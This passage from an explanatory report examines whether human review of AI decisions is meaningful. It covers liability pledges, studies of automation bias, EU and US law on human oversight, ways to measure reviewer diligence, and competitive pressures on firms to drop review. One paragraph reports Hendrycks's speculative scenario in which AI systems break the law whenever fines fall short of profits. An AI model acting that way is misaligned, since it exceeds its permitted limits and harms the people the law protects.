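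For the pledge to work, it has to be large enough to compensate the client on average, even though she can't prove every failure. It also can't exceed what the supplier can afford or what courts will enforce. Bauer combines these requirements in one condition:

ξκ̄ ≤ 1 − 1/(Mθ₀)

Here θ₀ is the client's basic chance of proving a failure, and ξκ̄ is the share of that chance she loses when the checker relies on the same AI model as the supplier and so misses some of the same mistakes. M is the largest usable pledge as a multiple of the client's loss, limited by either the supplier's money or the courts. The client's remaining chance of proving a failure must be at least 1/M.

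If θ₀ is 80 per cent and ξκ̄ is 0.25, the client can prove 60 per cent of failures. To cover a loss of $100,000 on average, the pledge must be at least $100,000 / 0.6, or about $167,000. If the supplier can pay $300,000 and courts will enforce a pledge of up to twice the loss, M is 2 and the condition holds, because ξκ̄ is below its limit of 0.375. The table shows how a single change can make the pledge fail.

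| Situation | Chance of proof | Pledge needed | Supplier can pay | Courts will enforce | Does the pledge work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | $167,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Checker shares more of the AI's errors (ξκ̄ = 0.4) | 48% | $208,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Supplier loses its insurance | 60% | $167,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Courts enforce only the actual loss | 60% | $167,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | No |

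The last row is close to the US position. According to Bauer, contract law there doesn't allow for the wider interests that can justify a larger payment in England. Since a UK Supreme Court ruling in 2015, English courts have struck down an agreed payment for breach only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party not in breach. Bauer suggests that a client's interest in having human experts available could count as legitimate, but he knows of no court that has accepted this.

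He also argues that courts are unlikely to protect an interest in human expertise if clients aren't paying for it, and that clients won't pay for it if courts won't enforce the pledges that make it credible. The market could therefore get stuck with pledges too small to prove anything. In his model, a deep and long enough withdrawal of insurance cover can cause this, and restoring the cover doesn't reverse it.

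Suppliers and clients may be able to avoid the problem by building the incentive into the price, because the English rule on penalties applies only to payments owed for breaking a contract. The Australian department's final instalment was a small incentive of this kind. But if the report was worth at least what the department had agreed to pay, Bauer's condition would require a pledge of more than A$440,000, and Deloitte's refund was less than a quarter of that.

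Bauer's model is unreviewed, and the compliance firm he runs could gain from greater demand for proof of human oversight. He calibrated it from legal sources and his own earlier work rather than estimating it from real contracts. A computer has checked some of the proofs, so those conclusions follow from his assumptions, but courts and clients may not behave as he assumes.

The model also doesn't apply to errors that anyone can check mechanically, such as a citation to a book that doesn't exist. It is meant for harder questions, such as whether Deloitte's recommendations were still sound after the citations were corrected. Deloitte assured the department that they were, after a review that it called independent, though its own chief risk officer directed it.

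## Whether reviewers catch errors, and how the law tests review

Deloitte's staff reviewed the AI's citations and still missed invented ones. Laws and contracts that require human review usually rely on the reviewer to catch such errors.

### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argued that the 41 policies he compiled have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They tend to follow algorithms that are wrong and overrule algorithms that are right, and explanations don't reliably help. Second, the policies make flawed systems easier to defend, because an agency can point to the official who reviews the output. If the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

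Suppose a city wants software that flags families for benefit fraud, and one flag in ten is wrong. The council might reject the software on its own but approve it if a caseworker must review every flag. If she catches one wrong flag in five, eight of every 100 flagged families still face a false accusation, which she has now approved. Green would require the agency to justify using the software at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal.

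Green concedes that some evidence suggests reviewers can catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a glitch had caused software to display some wrong risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had evidence besides the score, since they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

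Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight fails easily and can leave people responsible for harm they can't prevent, but they treat this as a design problem. In a hospital, for example, one radiologist might correct individual AI reports while a senior colleague audits a batch of decisions and a developer watches for declining accuracy over months. Green's evidence is mostly about the first of these jobs. He and Gaube's team agree that overseers need to be effective. They differ mainly over whether an agency should have to prove that its overseers are effective before it can use the system.

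### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does when signing off. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

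When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination of the two outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
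| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Approving every AI answer would have scored 73 per cent on the hotel reviews, which is better than people did by considering the answers and sometimes rejecting them. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, picking the right answer whenever either had it would have scored about 88 per cent on the hotel reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. People came close to that limit only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

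Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the same researchers have now found a similar pattern with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, an October preprint by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong.

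If the law forbids the AI to decide alone, AI-assisted decisions should be compared with those of an unaided person, and they are better on average. This is a reasonable reply to Green, but it is a stronger reason to let people use AI when they make decisions than to have them review decisions made by AI.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this comparison was exploratory and other differences between the experiments may explain the result. Dividing the work also conflicts with a firm's wish for a signature that shows who is responsible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person who can only accept or stop the machine's answer from one who works with the machine throughout. The first is more prone to automation bias and fatigue. But the more often person and machine exchange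 work, the harder it becomes to say who was responsible for the result.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

These averages don't show how often reviewers notice a wrong answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a fictitious AI product they believed was real. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A real product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would probably not reach a clinic.

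Another much-quoted figure comes from Wang and colleagues (2023), who had 40 clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI. Bauer cites their finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. That is a share of their errors, not of all the scans they read, and their accuracy rose from 87.2 per cent without AI to 96.4 per cent with it. At those rates, they would make about 128 errors in 1,000 scans without AI and 36 with it, about 16 of those 36 from automation bias.

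Training may not solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors, each with 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received ChatGPT's advice with errors planted in three of six cases, and scored about 73 per cent on diagnosis. The others received advice with no planted errors and scored about 85 per cent.

Doctors can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

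The best evidence that human readers and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored the mammograms, marked suspicious areas and sent most of the images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. According to results published in 2025, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. The AI group also needed 44 per cent fewer readings and had no significant increase in false alarms. A 2026 follow-up found that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The AI improved screening partly by directing the radiologists' attention to the cases that needed it most. But the trial didn't test AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

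### Why good AI is hard to check

Reviewers tend to miss more errors when they expect to find none. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in simulated baggage images. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent. If an AI is wrong once in 10,000 cases and a reviewer checks 240 cases a day, she will see a mistake about once every 42 working days.

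The more accurate an AI is, the more easily a reviewer's mistakes can outnumber her corrections. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 10,000 decisions and a reviewer corrects 30 of them. If she also wrongly reverses 1 per cent of the correct decisions, she adds about 100 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 120. She reduces the total only if she wrongly reverses fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the correct decisions.

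A reviewer's skills may also decline. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the two periods may explain some of the drop. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that tools that give direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, which later made even obvious errors harder to detect.

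A reviewer may be unable to catch some errors. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of an AI that finds tumours from patterns no human can see. A doctor can't verify such a finding by looking at the image for longer, though she may be able to order another test.

Even a reviewer who could catch an error needs time to do so. Green told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that overseers "are on a tight schedule", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). The table shows what it would take to review 2,880 decisions a day if one in 200 is wrong. It assumes that reviewers are paid $45 an hour and work for eight hours without a break, and that they catch 60 per cent of errors when they spend two minutes on each case and 5 per cent when they spend ten seconds.

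| | Two minutes a case | Ten seconds a case |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per reviewer per day | 240 | 2,880 |
| Reviewers needed | 12 | 1 |
| Daily cost | $4,320 | $360 |
| Errors caught | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| Errors missed | 5.8 | 13.7 |

The slower review costs about $500 for each additional error it catches. That is worth spending if a wrong refusal costs an applicant $6,000, but the bank pays for the review and the applicant gets most of the benefit.

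### What European law counts as review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for consent, some contracts and decisions that a law authorises, but people usually still have a right to have a person intervene.

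Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a firm can't use the word "solely" to escape the rule just by adding a signature. The guidelines say that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision, and who considers all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber in 2023, after drivers complained that software had effectively dismissed them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. In an ordinary negligence case, the drivers would have had to prove that the review was careless. Here, Uber lost because it couldn't show that it had carried out a proper review.

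In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score but would not fully explain how it had calculated it, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could avoid Article 22, and the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

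A loan officer's click therefore may not protect the company that supplies the score. But the court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. This shows how heavily lenders relied on the score, but not whether anyone had examined it, since a careful lender would also follow a very accurate score nearly every time.

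Britain has since changed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant provisions took effect in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The UK's data protection regulator had already warned in 2020 that rubber-stamping would not be enough. But the Act lets firms make most significant decisions by AI alone, as long as they tell the person affected and let her comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British bank therefore has less reason to fake a review, because it can usually automate the decision openly and offer a human review to applicants who object.

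The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for lending and hiring. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

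For most uses of facial recognition to identify people remotely, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second approver may take less care once someone else has approved, as happened at Pinsent Masons.

The EU postponed the duties for uses such as lending and hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028. The GDPR already lets courts examine some decisions about individuals, as happened in a case involving Uber. For such decisions, Bauer therefore goes too far in arguing that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether a firm's human fallback is real.

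A developer might also try to keep its system out of the high-risk class by placing a person between the system and the decision. According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, reject this if the person can't overturn the output. But a reviewer with every power Article 14 requires may still approve a case every ten seconds. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a minimum share of errors she must catch.

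### American rules on hiring and firing

*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) finds that American states use very different wording for human review. A 2025 Virginia law requires only some "human involvement" when AI contributes to important criminal justice decisions. Some bills excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the result, so a quick glance could be enough to deprive the public of that disclosure.

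California's SB 947 (2026), which covers decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, is more demanding. As Khan described the bill in August, employers could use an algorithm's recommendation only to assist a decision, and a human reviewer would have to corroborate it with evidence she had compiled herself. If software recommended dismissing a warehouse worker for slow scanning, his manager couldn't just accept the software's report. She might check the maintenance log and find that his scanner had been broken for two weeks. The hotline workers in Allegheny County also had this kind of independent evidence.

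It is unclear how much of that requirement has become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, in October 2025, and bills often lose strong wording as they progress. Khan notes that an earlier version of another California bill, SB 1011, would have banned performance targets that could pressure workers into accepting an AI's recommendations.

Regulations from California's privacy agency will also require many businesses to give people information and rights when automated technology largely replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including employment decisions. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Under a test that resembles the European one, a business can avoid these duties if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

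Htin proposes that American courts use negligence law to examine how a review is designed. A deployer would be negligent if it assigned someone to check an AI without designing the task around what people can actually do. One safeguard might be to require judges to write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. A claimant could point to missing safeguards without having to prove what the reviewer was thinking.

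### Measuring whether a reviewer reviews

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes ways to measure human review of automated software security, but the article is conceptual and doesn't test them. These measures would work in most other fields too, and four are especially useful for sign-off.

| Sign of substantive review | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | How often the reviewer notices known kinds of mistake | New kinds of mistake, and carelessness at other times if she can recognise a test |
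| Overrides compared with the AI's known error rate | Whether she changes about as many decisions as she should | Whether she changes the right ones |
| Time per case | Whether she had time to read the file | Whether she read it |
| Judgment recorded before she sees the AI's answer | What she would have decided alone, and how often the AI changes her mind | Whether her first answer was a careless guess |

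Airports already test screeners this way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners find out afterwards whether they caught them. Planting errors regularly may also help a reviewer stay alert, because errors are then less rare. But small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. A bank would also have to make sure that no planted refusal reached a real applicant.

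A low number of overrides is much stronger evidence that a reviewer is missing errors once the firm knows how often the AI is wrong. If a reviewer approves all 5,000 cases she sees in a month and the AI is wrong once in 200, she has probably let about 25 errors through. If she overrides 25, she may have caught every error or reversed 25 correct decisions. To find out, the firm needs someone else to re-examine her overrides and a random sample of her approvals. It needs a sample like that anyway to estimate the AI's error rate.

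Time per case is the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to fake. Cigna's 1.2 seconds was too short to read a case properly, but a firm could meet a two-minute minimum by disabling the "approve" button for two minutes while the reviewer answered email. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that reviewers also explain their decisions in their own words. That would be harder to fake if they couldn't ask another AI to write the explanation.

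If a reviewer records her own judgment before seeing the AI's, comparing it with her final decision can show why she misses errors. Suppose the AI makes ten mistakes in 1,000 cases. If she gets six of those ten right on her own but keeps her answer in only two of the six after seeing the AI's, she is competent but defers too much. If she gets none of the ten right on her own, she needs better training or more information. Recording the judgment takes extra time, and it works poorly when the AI's output is a long draft instead of a yes or no.

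Recording what reviewers think before they see the AI's answer also creates evidence against the firm. Mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, but in that scenario his first reading was wrong too. If he had correctly identified the bleed and then changed his mind to agree with an AI that missed it, the patient's lawyer could show the jury his original answer. A firm that wants signatures mainly for legal protection therefore has a reason not to record those first judgments.

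## Whether the pressure survives competition and better AI

Whether a firm has a reason to check its reviewers' work depends largely on who pays for a mistake and who would notice a bad review. The table compares the nine cases on both.

| Case | Who pays for a mistake | Must a human sign? | Can she detect errors? | Does anyone check her work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European product liability | Developer if the product is defective, deployer if careless | No | Depends on her time and information | A court, if the victim sues | Signatures protect deployers more than developers |
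| Lawyers | The lawyer and her firm | Yes, for court filings | Fake citations easily, bad advice less so | Judges and opponents, for citations | Courts catch fakes, but bad advice mostly escapes |
| Doctors | Doctor, hospital or their insurers | Usually | Often, but she may defer to the AI | A court, after harm | Doctors stay, but have reason to agree with the AI |
| Health insurers | Insurer or employer, usually just the unpaid bill | Often, for refusals on medical grounds | Yes, if she opens the file | Rarely, as few patients appeal | A refusal can take seconds |
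| Automated cars | Driver, maker or insurer, depending on the law | No, but many systems need a supervisor | Only if she is watching | Her employer or the car's sensors, to varying degrees | Supervisors can take more blame than their control warrants |
| Liability insurance | Insurer, or the firm if its policy excludes AI | Seldom an explicit term | Depends on the task | Seldom before a claim | Little reward for careful review so far |
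| Named executives | Mostly the firm, sometimes the executive | Yes for accounts, no for single decisions | Patterns, but not every error | Auditors and regulators | Control of systems, with few reviewers required |
| Company boards | Mostly the company | Directors must usually be human | Only what reports reveal | Courts, in Delaware mainly for bad faith | Humans at the top only |
| Customers | The supplier | Only if the contract says so | Sometimes | The customer, if able | Refunds can replace review |

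Most of these arrangements do more to keep a person involved than to make her review effective. Review tends to be better when an outsider can easily find an error and the reviewer or her employer bears the consequences of missing it. Lawyers' citations meet both conditions, but health insurers' refusals seldom do.

There are exceptions to this pattern, in which someone is accountable but nobody approves each decision. A bank's head of lending can control an automated system by checking samples of its decisions and switching it off if necessary. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, but the award was too small to justify hiring anyone to approve the chatbot's answers. Britain's law on self-driving cars makes a company responsible for the driving so that the person behind the wheel can stop watching the road.

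### What the two sides predict

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tells a story he calls speculative about how a company might stop checking an AI's output. People check it carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks "in the name of efficiency". Companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

Hendrycks lists regulation as one of the institutions that could counter this pressure. But in his story, some AI systems break the law when the fines don't exceed the profits, and he expects them to do better than systems that never break it. The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to pay for review. If skipping a required review brings a $50,000 fine but regulators catch one violation in 50, a firm that cares only about money will spend at most $1,000 to comply.

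Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect such measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more value it sacrifices. They don't discuss liability for harm. They also say that AI works in a "regulatory vacuum", while an employer of people must comply with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes. That overstates the vacuum, since lawyers, doctors and lenders must follow their professions' rules whether or not they use AI. But employing a human reviewer does bring costs, such as payroll taxes, that software avoids.

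The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people will stay in control of AI and that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling it. They expect market forces to bring about most of this, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", and want regulation to reinforce those forces. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the institute, counts regulation among the "speed limits" between a new AI capability and its economic impact.

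Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to keep this control through audits, monitoring that calls in a person when needed, and automatic cut-offs, rather than by having a person approve every decision. They write that in most settings, approving every decision "either devolves into the human acting as a rubber stamp or is outcompeted" by something less safe. They therefore agree with Kulveit and colleagues that the loan officer's job is at risk, but are more hopeful about the head of lending.

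Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from earlier races to cut spending on safety in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation, where companies could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents. They argue that such a race ends once regulation makes companies bear that cost themselves, and they list liability as one way to do this. Of the four makers of self-driving cars they compare, Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and now leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

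Four companies are too few to prove that safety caused success, and Waymo also had a rich parent company and an early start. Its taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so its success didn't depend on a person watching the road. Competition and regulation may have rewarded the safest company, but they didn't preserve the safety operator's job.

Both forecasts also depend on how far AI improves. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still made expensive mistakes that people could catch, it would still be worth paying people to review its decisions.

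### Rivals under laxer laws

Britain could make lenders check every refusal properly while another country did not. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other towards lax rules, since most accidents from careless use of AI happen in the country that uses it. They compare this with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries hold back, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least power.

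The danger depends on whether customers can buy the service from abroad. A foreign lender generally needs British authorisation to lend to British consumers, wherever its computers are. The EU makes importers liable for defective products from outside the bloc. But a company can buy a market report from almost anywhere. A local consultancy that spends 40 hours of expert time at $150 an hour checking a report adds $6,000 to its costs. A foreign rival can skip the checking, and a dissatisfied customer may find it impractical to sue it abroad.

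Competition can also change the local law. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that talk of a race between the United States and China did not seem to have slowed regulation, citing about 700 AI bills introduced in American states in 2024. The number of bills is weak evidence of how strict they were. The EU has since postponed its rules on high-risk AI, partly over concerns about competitiveness. A lender that keeps its reviewers because the law requires them could dismiss them if that requirement were dropped.

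### Developers who offer to pay

A developer could offer an indemnity, a promise to cover its customer's losses if somebody sues. Many contracts now shift costs onto the customer instead. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how companies that create AI use liability limits, indemnities from their customers and warranty disclaimers to reduce what they owe. But since 2023 Microsoft and Google have offered to cover some business customers against copyright claims over AI output. A developer confident in its product might extend such a promise to wrong decisions, much as Volvo and Mercedes-Benz did for automated driving.

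Suppose a bank spends $15 a file on human review, which cuts its expected legal bill from $20 to $3. It keeps the reviewers because its total cost is $18 with them and $20 without. If the developer then offers to cover all claims for $12 a file, the bank saves $6 a file by accepting and dismissing the reviewers. The developer breaks even if better software cuts expected claims from $20 to $12 a file. More applicants might then be wrongly refused than under human review, and those who don't sue would get nothing.

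An indemnity can't replace the human everywhere, because it can't stop a regulator from disciplining a lawyer or satisfy a law that reserves the decision for a doctor. The developer might also make the indemnity conditional on a person approving each output, much as Microsoft makes its copyright promise conditional on customers using its content filters. Unless the developer inspected the approvals, an approval requirement would keep a person in the decision without giving her time to review it.

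### Firms with little to lose

As in the European example, a firm with too little money to pay for the harm it causes has less reason to review, and it can undercut a careful rival. If two companies use AI to renew prescriptions, and one renewal in 200,000 causes an injury worth $2 million, the expected harm is $10 a renewal. A $3 check by a doctor would halve that harm. A well-funded company that must pay for all the harm therefore expects to spend $8 a renewal with the check and $10 without it.

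Its rival has only $500,000. Without the check, the rival expects to lose $2.50 a renewal, because a victim can't collect more than the rival owns. With the check, it would spend $4.25 a renewal. It can therefore skip the doctor and undercut the well-funded company by up to $5.50 a renewal. At 20,000 renewals a year, it would operate for ten years on average before causing a serious injury.

Compulsory insurance could close this gap. If both companies had to insure the full $2 million, and an insurer charged $10 a renewal without the check and $5 with it, the check would save each company a net $2 a renewal. Utah did not require Doctronic to carry such insurance.

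A large company may also be unable to pay for all the harm it could cause. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an AI agent that runs on almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. The threat of bankruptcy would not give its operator enough reason to prevent a loss many times larger than the company's value.

### When refusing AI becomes careless

Better AI could also change what courts regard as careful. *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugs without working radios, shows how. In March 1928 the *Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges off New Jersey when a gale sank two of the barges. Forecasters had warned of the weather by radio, and Judge Learned Hand found that the tugs' masters would have taken shelter if they had received the forecasts. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Few owners supplied one, but Hand wrote that a whole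 trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

A lawyer could make the same argument about a hospital that doesn't use AI to look for brain bleeds. If the program costs $20 a scan and clearly prevents enough harm, the hospital may be negligent even if other hospitals don't use it. Courts have seldom found medical providers negligent for following their profession's common practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court cited *The T.J. Hooper* when it found two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The state legislature responded the next year with a law meant to restore the professional standard.

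A duty to use AI would not alone remove the doctor. The tug's master got a forecast by radio, but he still decided whether to seek shelter. The doctor's position weakens if evidence shows that doctors who overrule the AI usually make things worse. Suppose a hospital finds that its doctors were right in only 30 of 100 cases where they overruled the AI. A patient harmed in one of the other 70 will ask why the hospital let the doctor do so. The hospital might then forbid doctors to overrule the AI without a colleague's consent, or forbid it altogether. Under a complete ban, the doctor could still sign, but only to approve what the AI had decided.

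Hand's reasoning can also count against firms that review badly. Planting 50 test errors a year, at two minutes each, would cost $75 in reviewer time at $45 an hour, plus the cost of preparing the tests. A court could decide that an insurer should have run such tests even if its competitors did not. No court appears to have ruled this way, but the argument could apply to an entire industry whose reviewers approve decisions in ten seconds.

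### Shared rules, licences and large judgments

State laws that require a doctor's review stop health insurers from undercutting each other by skipping the review, but insurers can still do so by rushing the doctor. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their economic power to try to change such rules.

A licence protects the reviewer's job more firmly, because an unlicensed rival can't take her clients by charging less. Only a legislator, regulator or court can let that rival into the market, as Utah did for prescription renewals. Lawyers and doctors are therefore better protected from competition than loan officers, but their protection depends more on political decisions.

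The work that remains for people could still get worse. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people and companies will invest less in skills they expect AI to take over. A law firm might stop hiring trainees to research and draft, for example, while its partners continue to sign the briefs. The effect on the firm's work might be small for years, but once those partners retired, their successors could be licensed without having learned to spot a weak argument.

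A large judgment can change what companies do even if few similar cases reach a jury. The verdict of about $243 million against Tesla was roughly four times the settlement Tesla had turned down. If that verdict survives the appeal, lawyers for other crash victims can ask for more, and carmakers will have more reason to monitor whether drivers are watching the road. Companies can also improve the software until nobody has to watch, which could make the roads safer without preserving human supervision.

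### Moving liability outside the loop

Tschider, a law professor, wants to move liability from the human in the loop to people outside it, such as those who choose the data and those who design, train and test the system. She argues that "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". She proposes legislation that would cover design, testing, governance and later reviews, and would let injured people sue.

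She is also concerned about contracts that make consumers supervise AI they can't understand. Suppose software for an insulin pump recommends an overdose, and the patient confirms it and is injured. If the patient's damages are $500,000 and a jury finds her 40 per cent at fault, most American states would let her recover $300,000 for negligence. A minority still apply the older rule of contributory negligence, under which she could recover nothing.

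Under Tschider's approach, a developer would gain much less from having someone else to blame. It could still recommend human review, but mainly because review reduced the harm it had to pay for. This approach would address the problem at Tempe better than prosecuting Vasquez did, because Uber's managers had made her lapse more likely.

However, developers don't control how their customers use reviewers. If a developer pays for every overdose, a hospital could save money by giving its pharmacist only ten seconds to check each dose. The rule would also have to reach the hospital manager who sets that pace. Tschider's criticism concentrates on the companies that create AI, but the manager is outside the loop too.

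Such a reform probably wouldn't keep human reviewers permanently. In the European example, better AI made review more expensive than the harm it prevented, so a company that paid for all the harm would stop reviewing. Tschider wants to make AI safer, and her proposal could do that even if it removed some human reviewers.

### Audits and California's SB 813

Another possible reform would reward companies for passing an independent audit. An auditor could check whether reviewers have enough time and whether they catch planted errors, neither of which a signature can show. But if passing also protected companies from lawsuits, they might look for the most lenient auditor.

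California considered giving companies that protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses a version of the bill that would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a defence to the claim, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The analysis objected that immunity "disincentivizes careful planning" and leaves injured people with losses they aren't responsible for.

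The governor signed a very different bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity or safe harbour and doesn't require developers or users of AI to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm from AI, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts already treat compliance with industry standards much the same way, so this probably changes little.

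Suppose an AI product causes $50 million of injuries a year and victims recover 60 per cent of that, so its developer pays $30 million. Under the 2025 bill, certification could have reduced the payment to zero without preventing any injuries. Under the law as signed, an audit might help the developer persuade some juries that it took care. If that lowered the share victims recover to 50 per cent, the developer would pay $25 million, and the audit's shield value would be $5 million. If the audit also led to changes that prevented a fifth of the injuries, the developer would pay $20 million.

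The audits could matter more than their voluntary status suggests. BSA, a software trade group, warned that the bill could create an expectation that companies need a state-designated verifier. A plaintiff could then argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a careful developer would have used one. Under SB 813, failing to meet one of the bill's standards does not by itself establish liability, but a jury could still consider the failure along with other evidence.

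The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for the auditors. Auditors may accept payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. An audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. At a Californian health insurer, those controls could include the doctors who must consider a patient's history before refusing care. The agency could favour auditors who test how often these doctors catch mistakes, but the law does not require it to.
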